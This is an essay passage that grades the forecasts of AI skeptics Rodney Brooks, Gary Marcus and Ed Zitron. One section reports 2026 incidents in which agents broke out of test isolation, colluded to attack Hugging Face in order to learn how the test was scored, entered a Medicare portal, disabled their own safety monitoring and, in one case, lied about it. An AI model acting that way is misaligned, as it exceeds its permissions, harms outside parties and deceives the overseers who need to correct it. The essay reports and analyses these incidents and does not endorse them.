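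Brooks made two claims that should be judged separately. He wrote that the challenges from very capable machines would not be "sudden and unexpected". He also wrote that there would not be AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us. The first claim doesn't support the second, because a machine could become dangerous slowly. Williams similarly says that skeptical arguments in general show, at most, that believers in superintelligence are wrong about its speed and scale, not about the direction AI is heading.

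The record of releases supports Brooks's view that advanced AI would arrive gradually. From GPT-2 in 2019 to Astra in 2026, OpenAI released a major new model almost every year, and each had a weaker predecessor that people could study. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's properties and effects won't change abruptly when it crosses some agreed threshold, and that a company's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act.

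In 2026, however, results came in bursts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and solutions to many conjectures in combinatorics. A 16-year-old student produced some of these with an AI system she ran from a laptop. Before AI, according to VentureBeat, a landmark conjecture was settled perhaps once a decade.

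AI hacking ability also jumped. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of it, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

Steady improvement can produce bursts like these, because a system solves no famous problems until its ability reaches their level, and then it may solve several in quick succession. The jumps of 2026 are therefore compatible with Brooks's view of how machines develop. But he also concluded that people would see the changes coming, and in mathematics they did not. Less than two years before AI first solved a problem of that stature, the median AI researcher expected this to happen in about 2054.

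Outsiders also see less of the gradual progress than developers do. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI's staff could watch that model's abilities develop, while everyone else learned of them from the result.

How long people have to adapt depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a government needs two years to write rules for AI agents. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, agents will be able to complete tasks about 11 times as long by the time the rules are ready. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, the tasks will be 64 times as long. Brooks was right that weaker machines would come first, but too relaxed about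 how long the intermediate stages would last.

### Agents that ignored their instructions

Brooks expected badly behaved machines to appear along the way, and they did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

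By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

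OpenAI said the monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, sees a deeper fault in the training. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports his concern that developers reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. METR's finding about the Hugging Face attack fits this explanation.

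Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, even if a fault in training sounds less alarming than a hostile machine. The disagreement is largely about whether developers can correct such faults before agents can do much more damage. Brooks expects people to adjust their machines along the way, which assumes that they notice the bad behavior and can remove it. If training removes only the behavior that developers detect, it may also teach agents to avoid detection.

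Salvaggio calls 2026 "the year of rogue AI that wasn't" and accuses AI companies of raising their valuations with stories about a product powerful enough to end all life. Such a motive is a good reason to distrust a company's grand predictions, but a weaker reason to dismiss the break-ins. An outside organization investigated one of them, and both break-ins affected organizations that had nothing to gain from exaggerating AI's power.

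The incidents show that AI agents can pursue aims their developers did not intend, sometimes in large groups and at the expense of outsiders. If "values different from ours" means only that, Brooks was wrong to say it would not happen. But the incidents do not show that any agent wanted to hurt people, or that an agent with such a wish could destroy humanity. METR identified the motive as an interest in a score. The incidents also don't show that people are safe from such agents, since a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal without any hostility, as a factory owner can poison a river to save money.

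Nobody can tell from 19 cases how common such behavior is without also knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents went unnoticed.

The lack of a catastrophe so far only weakly supports Brooks's claim that machines will not try to destroy us. If the risk had been 2% a year since 2017, the chance of nine years without a catastrophe would still have been 0.98⁹, or about 83%. For most of that time, AI systems were also far too limited to make a serious attempt.

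## How did the skeptics' own forecasts turn out?

Several skeptics have made their own forecasts, so we can check whether people who took the warnings seriously predicted well. Brooks has the longest and most carefully dated record. On January 1, 2018, he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

Most of the predictions are "no earlier than" forecasts, which Brooks abbreviates as NET. "BY 2028" means that something will have happened by 2028, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions combine NET and BY to give a range of dates.

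Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. He thought electric cars were fairly easy because carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windows. If nobody had demonstrated an idea even in a laboratory, he predicted it would take a long time. He then allowed time for adoption, though he suspected he was still allowing too little. By the same method, he would have expected IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

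### Twelve of Brooks's forecasts

In mid-2026 Brooks closed every remaining prediction with a date before 2030. He settled seven of them early because he saw no chance that events would change the result before the deadline. That left 19 open. The table lists 12 of his forecasts about cars, AI and robots, with the grade a stricter reader might give each one.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Brooks's grade | Stricter grade |
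|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | NET 2022 | Phoenix suburbs in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 | Right | Right if suburbs don't count |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo was in three at the start of 2025 | Right | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
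| Driverless taxis with a free choice of stops | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong by about eight years |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city is known to plan it | First date right, second in danger | The same |
| Popular press says the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Some articles said AI had been oversold | Right | Wrong |
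| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Brooks thought many already did by 2020 | Too pessimistic | Impossible to judge |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models | Right | Half right at best |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No demonstration by January 2026 | Right | Right |
| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
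| Robots in use that carry packages from van to house | NET 2028 | No convincing demonstration | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Fluent chatbots with limited memory | Too optimistic | Roughly right |

This record is good compared with the promises of the time. When Brooks gave 2022 as the earliest date for even a restricted driverless taxi service, General Motors was promising robotaxis in big cities by 2019. A city planner or investor would have made fewer mistakes by relying on Brooks than on the carmakers.

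But every forecast that a strict reader would mark right without qualification was that something would not happen before a certain date. Brooks did less well when he predicted that something would happen.

### The disputed grades

Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought this had not quite happened. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) decided that "we are there", citing an Economist article about people starting to understand AI's limitations. The article is good evidence that some journalists had become disappointed with AI, but only weak evidence that they thought deep learning was finished. Deep learning soon became far more prominent.

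Brooks's prediction about the "next big thing" in AI is harder to grade. He expected it between 2023 and 2027 and said it would come from already published research. He gave himself credit when language models captured public attention in 2023, because the paper their design is based on had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admitted he was lucky with the date and had no idea in 2018 that it would be language models. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

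However, language models are a form of deep learning, not a successor to it. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had raised this problem in a comment on the original post, comparing deep learning to heat engines in general, which survived the decline of the steam engine. Brooks answered that he expected the techniques to stay but the hype to move to something new, which graduate students would mention more often than "deep learning" in their applications. His grade is reasonable by that standard, but a reader who saw only the table would have expected a successor to deep learning and would have been wrong to invest in one.

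The grade for the free-choice taxi forecast depends on whether remote help disqualifies Waymo. Brooks relaxed his rule against remote help for the 50-city forecast but not for this one. He also objects that Waymo's cars choose where to pick him up and rarely stop right at his house.

Brooks judged his forecast about the conversational agent more strictly. By 2025 a chatbot could hold a long, varied conversation and use notes from earlier ones, which many people would say met the description. Brooks wanted an agent that kept up with events in people's lives, and he suggested that such an agent might already exist, with poorer language, if language models had not come along.

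The table also omits a forecast that a strict reader might mark wrong. Brooks gave 2023 as the earliest date for driverless delivery vehicles in a restricted part of a major American city, but Nuro began delivering Domino's pizzas in part of Houston in April 2021, using a small vehicle with nobody on board. Nuro's service was very limited, but Brooks's forecast was also about a very limited service.

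### Why "no earlier than" forecasts flatter a pessimist

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks's forecast about robots that help old people will be equally right whether the robots arrive in 2028 or 2128. A forecaster can therefore make such a forecast safer by choosing a later date. Someone who wrote "NET 2050" beside every startling promise in 2018 would have had hardly any failures so far.

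The Brier score has the same weakness when all the questions are of this kind. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twelve events a 10% chance of happening before its date, and only one does. The score is (11 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 12, or about 0.08, which looks excellent. But someone who knew nothing about robots could have made the same forecasts. To show knowledge, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

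A forecast is much more informative when it gives a latest date as well as an earliest one. In his spaceflight table, Brooks predicted that regular suborbital tourist flights, more than one a week, would begin no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the earliest date but wrong about the latest, because Virgin Galactic stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026. With only the earliest date, the forecast would have counted as a complete success.

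Twenty-five of the 32 predictions in the tables on cars and on AI and robotics have no latest date. Brooks acknowledged the problem in 2021, when he said he might eventually use a different color for "no earlier than" forecasts that were technically right but described events that still hadn't happened years later. By January 2026 he thought his predictions had been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had expected more progress on robots for elderly people, and wrote that the real date was much later than 2028.

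This is useful evidence about robotics, because even a well-informed pessimist expected faster progress than there was. It also means that many of his successful dates are of little use for predicting when the technology will arrive.

### The problem with self-grading

Brooks has made his forecasts fairly easy to check. The original post is still online, and he has explained his grades every year. He also foresaw in 2018 that people would claim the things he predicted had already happened.

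Even so, a forecaster who grades himself decides what his forecasts meant after seeing the result. In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader complained that the standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that Waymo could probably never meet it. Another suggested putting the forecasts on an independent platform such as Metaculus, where other people would judge whether they came true.

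Someone keeping an outside record would also catch simple mistakes. Brooks's original table gives 2022 as the earliest date for the first driverless taxi service, and so does his January 2021 scorecard. His later scorecards give 2021, although he says he has not changed that column. This looks like a copying error and did not affect his grade, but "no earlier than 2021" is a weaker claim than his original "no earlier than 2022".

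Newspapers can make a forecaster's assessment of his own predictions look independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described Brooks as fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time" and reported that the next big thing had arrived in 2023 in the form of language models. The latter claim was Brooks's own verdict on the forecast that LeCun had questioned.

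Forecasters' records also depend on which questions they choose to answer. Brooks improved his by leaving out a prediction he had nearly included, the date when bitcoin, then about $14,000, would fall to $200. He sensibly omitted it because he had no expertise in the subject.

### What the tables leave out

Only one of the 14 predictions in the AI and robotics table, the one about a conversational agent, is directly about what a program can do with language, and none is about mathematics or programming. Five are about the opinions of academics, journalists or investors, and most of the rest are about robots. The tables therefore hardly test how well Brooks could forecast the abilities that surprised forecasters most.

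Brooks's remarks outside the tables suggest how he might have done. Below the AI table, he wrote in 2018 that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate problems. Two and a half years later, GPT-3 was doing many different tasks. In January 2021 Brooks dismissed it as a Ouija board in which people saw what they wished to see, and predicted that its rants would "not let it be part of any serious product". In June 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. ChatGPT, based on a later model in the same series, followed in 2022.

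Brooks was right that GPT-3 often wrote nonsense and that journalists had exaggerated its intelligence. But he wrongly treated the faults of one model as a limit on what developers could achieve with the method.

His later comments are more mixed. In January 2025, Brooks (2025) thought that making language models bigger was probably no longer improving them as promised. Over the next year, other methods produced unusually fast progress. He also said that coding was not about to disappear as a job, which is still true. A year later he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, though he called programming a narrow field.

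Brooks has added five predictions for the ten years to 2036. One is that developers will surround language models with mechanisms that restrict the models' output and actions, and that companies will compete mainly on those mechanisms. Another is that researchers will explore replacements for today's artificial neurons without finding a clear winner. The new predictions cover software more than the old tables did, but they are also vaguer, so their grades will depend even more on the grader.

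### Two AI models grade Marcus

Marcus has made far more claims about language models than Brooks has. The largest attempt to score Marcus's claims is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026). It covers 2,218 testable claims in 474 Substack posts that Marcus published from May 2022 onward. Claude and ChatGPT compared the claims with the evidence available on March 2, 2026.

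Where there was enough evidence to judge, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He was most accurate about specific technical faults, such as security weaknesses in language models, and least accurate when he predicted that the AI industry would crash. The two models' assessments matched for both kinds of claim but differed on less clear cases.

In a discussion on frontpage, davegoldblatt explained that ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and checked them against documents published by AI companies, while Claude judged each of the 2,218 claims separately. There is no published list of the evidence Claude used. The headline figures come from Claude's verdicts, and ChatGPT's served as a more cautious check.

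No person verified the verdicts. Language models were judging claims about the faults of language models, and davegoldblatt admitted to having no clean answer to that problem. One reader also pointed out that company blogs are a poor source for confirming that a company is doing badly. The data are public, so anyone can check a sample, but until somebody does, the results are suggestive at most.

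Even with perfect grading, the share of correct claims would be a poor measure of forecasting skill, because most claims of this kind describe the present. Suppose a critic correctly reports 95 mistakes by current models and wrongly predicts that the next model will repeat five of them. The critic is right 95% of the time but is no help in predicting the next model. A reader on frontpage suggested scoring linked claims together, so that true statements would earn less when Marcus used them to support a false conclusion.

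Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) revisits Marcus's lists of problems for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The lists were accurate when Marcus wrote them, but the next models solved most of the problems. Counting true and false claims would give him credit for every accurate example, but a forecaster would care mainly about the conclusion.

The March 2026 cutoff also helps him because it excludes most of that year's results in mathematics, which would probably change some verdicts about reasoning.

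### Turning Marcus's predictions around

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tested Marcus's predictions for 2024 by inverting each of them. This test is useful because a prediction is not very informative if both it and its opposite could pass as correct. Marcus made seven predictions in March 2024 about how the year would end, and a reader can invert them like this.

| Marcus's prediction | Its opposite | Did the opposite clearly fail? |
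|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than seven | Yes |
| No massive advance, and no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | A massive advance | No; OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 |
| Price wars | Stable or rising prices | Yes |
| Very little protection from competitors for anyone | A lasting lead for one company | Mostly |
| No robust solution to made-up facts | A robust solution | Yes |
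| Modest lasting use by companies | Wide lasting use | No; it depends on "modest" and "lasting" |
| Modest profits, shared among many companies | Large profits for AI developers | Yes, though leading developers were losing money |

Marcus correctly predicted two market developments, price wars and the spread of GPT-4-level models. He was also right that models would continue to make up facts, at a time when some developers expected to fix the problem soon.

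The forecast that matters most for predicting AI's abilities held up least well. It was right that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 in 2024. But o1 and o3 introduced the method behind much of the next two years' progress, so someone who had predicted a massive advance could also reasonably claim to have been right.

Marcus (2024) declared in one headline that language models had been confirmed to have reached a point of diminishing returns, which was largely true of pretraining but misleading about AI as a whole. In another, he wrote that generative AI was not going to make programming ten times as productive. That has held up, at least on average. METR's second trial found time savings of between 4% and 18%, and even technical workers' own estimates in 2026 were closer to a doubling in the value of their work.

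### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has also bet on his views, which forces both sides to agree on terms in advance. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage drew up their list of ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

The outcome is still undecided. The table is a rough assessment for late 2026, based on tests that are similar to the tasks but rarely identical.

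| Task | Where AI stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Plausible, but no agreed test |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | Plausible, but no agreed test |
| Write short biographies without made-up facts | Doubtful, because models still invent facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close: GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3's small games |
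| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Doubtful without a separate check |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doubtful, given the scores on FrontierCode |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No good evidence |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | No good evidence |
| Make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery | Arguable, after the proofs of 2026 |
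| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Close: AI has written several major proofs in Lean |

Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. If it can write neither a prizewinning book nor a prizewinning screenplay, it has to do all the others, including the three where reliability is the obstacle. Marcus is therefore still in a strong position, although the mathematical results have made the bet closer than it looked in 2024.

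The stakes reveal more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance. (Neither man keeps the money, so they may also have had other reasons to accept these odds.)

In 2022, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by 2029. Four of the tasks closely resemble those about films, novels, code and proofs in his later bet with Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not take up the offer. It would have been riskier for Marcus than the later bet, because he would have lost even if AI failed at both cooking and flawless programming but managed the other three tasks. The deadline was also two years later than Brundage's.

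### Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, goes much further than Brooks or Marcus. In 2026, the programmer Dan Luu checked a number of Zitron's predictions and found that nearly all of those whose dates had passed were wrong (*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*).

| What Zitron said or implied | What happened |
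|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue grew 15% and 17% in 2025 |
| Language models could not improve much beyond their 2024 level | They improved greatly, especially in mathematics and programming |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
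| The coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to. The sample could still be unrepresentative, and Luu expected the article to contain errors. But Luu does not seem biased toward optimists. In 2022 Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil, who claimed to be right 86% of the time, was right about 7% of the time on the same predictions.

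Luu left out claims that could hardly fail. For example, Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The prediction came true when OpenAI raised the money, but any company whose costs exceed its income must do one or the other.

Including such claims would barely affect a Brier score. A correct forecast at 99.9% confidence adds 0.000001 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.998. Zitron gives no percentages, but he said Google should have fired its chief executive over the Gemini target. Luu treats such language as expressing near-certainty, and nearly certain forecasters should almost never be wrong.

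Zitron's reasons were also poor. He cited an outside company's estimate of Facebook's visitors, instead of Meta's own figures, as evidence of Meta's decline. He said that Google was forcing AI into all its products because it was desperate for growth, yet he also thought it could not find 500 million users for one of them. The journalist Timothy Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one.

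Some of Zitron's larger claims could still come true. AI companies may lose much of their value, and Luu accepts that even OpenAI and Anthropic could fail, but adds that this would change who profits from AI more than what existing models can do. Zitron has since written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and he now makes fewer dated predictions. That will protect him from further failed predictions, but it makes his forecasts less useful to anyone deciding when to sell shares or which skills to learn.

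### What responsible skepticism looks like now

In November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Williams tried to work out which skeptical views were still defensible. He considered three claims that many people in AI safety accept: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterward.

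Williams doubts all three, but he expects a responsible skeptic to start with what AI can already do. That rules out dismissing current models as fancy autocomplete or confidently announcing that deep learning is about to hit a wall. By this standard, Zitron is not a responsible skeptic, and neither was Marcus when he wrote his essay about the wall. Williams cites Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker as examples of responsible skeptics.

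He also concedes that the people he affectionately calls crazy seem to have the better record of forecasting AI's abilities. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo was later lead author of *AI 2027*.

Williams's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. That is a fair starting point, but evidence can move a forecaster far from it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a transformation of the world within a few years, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Someone could reasonably remain a skeptic at 17% and still think that a government should prepare.

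Williams reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He knows of no skeptical argument strong enough to rule out the three claims, so he thinks skeptics must accept that the claims may be true and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Brooks's tables were cautious, but their format gave him no way to express a view like that. "No earlier than 2048" gives one date, but someone planning for the 2030s would also need to know how likely Brooks thought that date was to be wrong.
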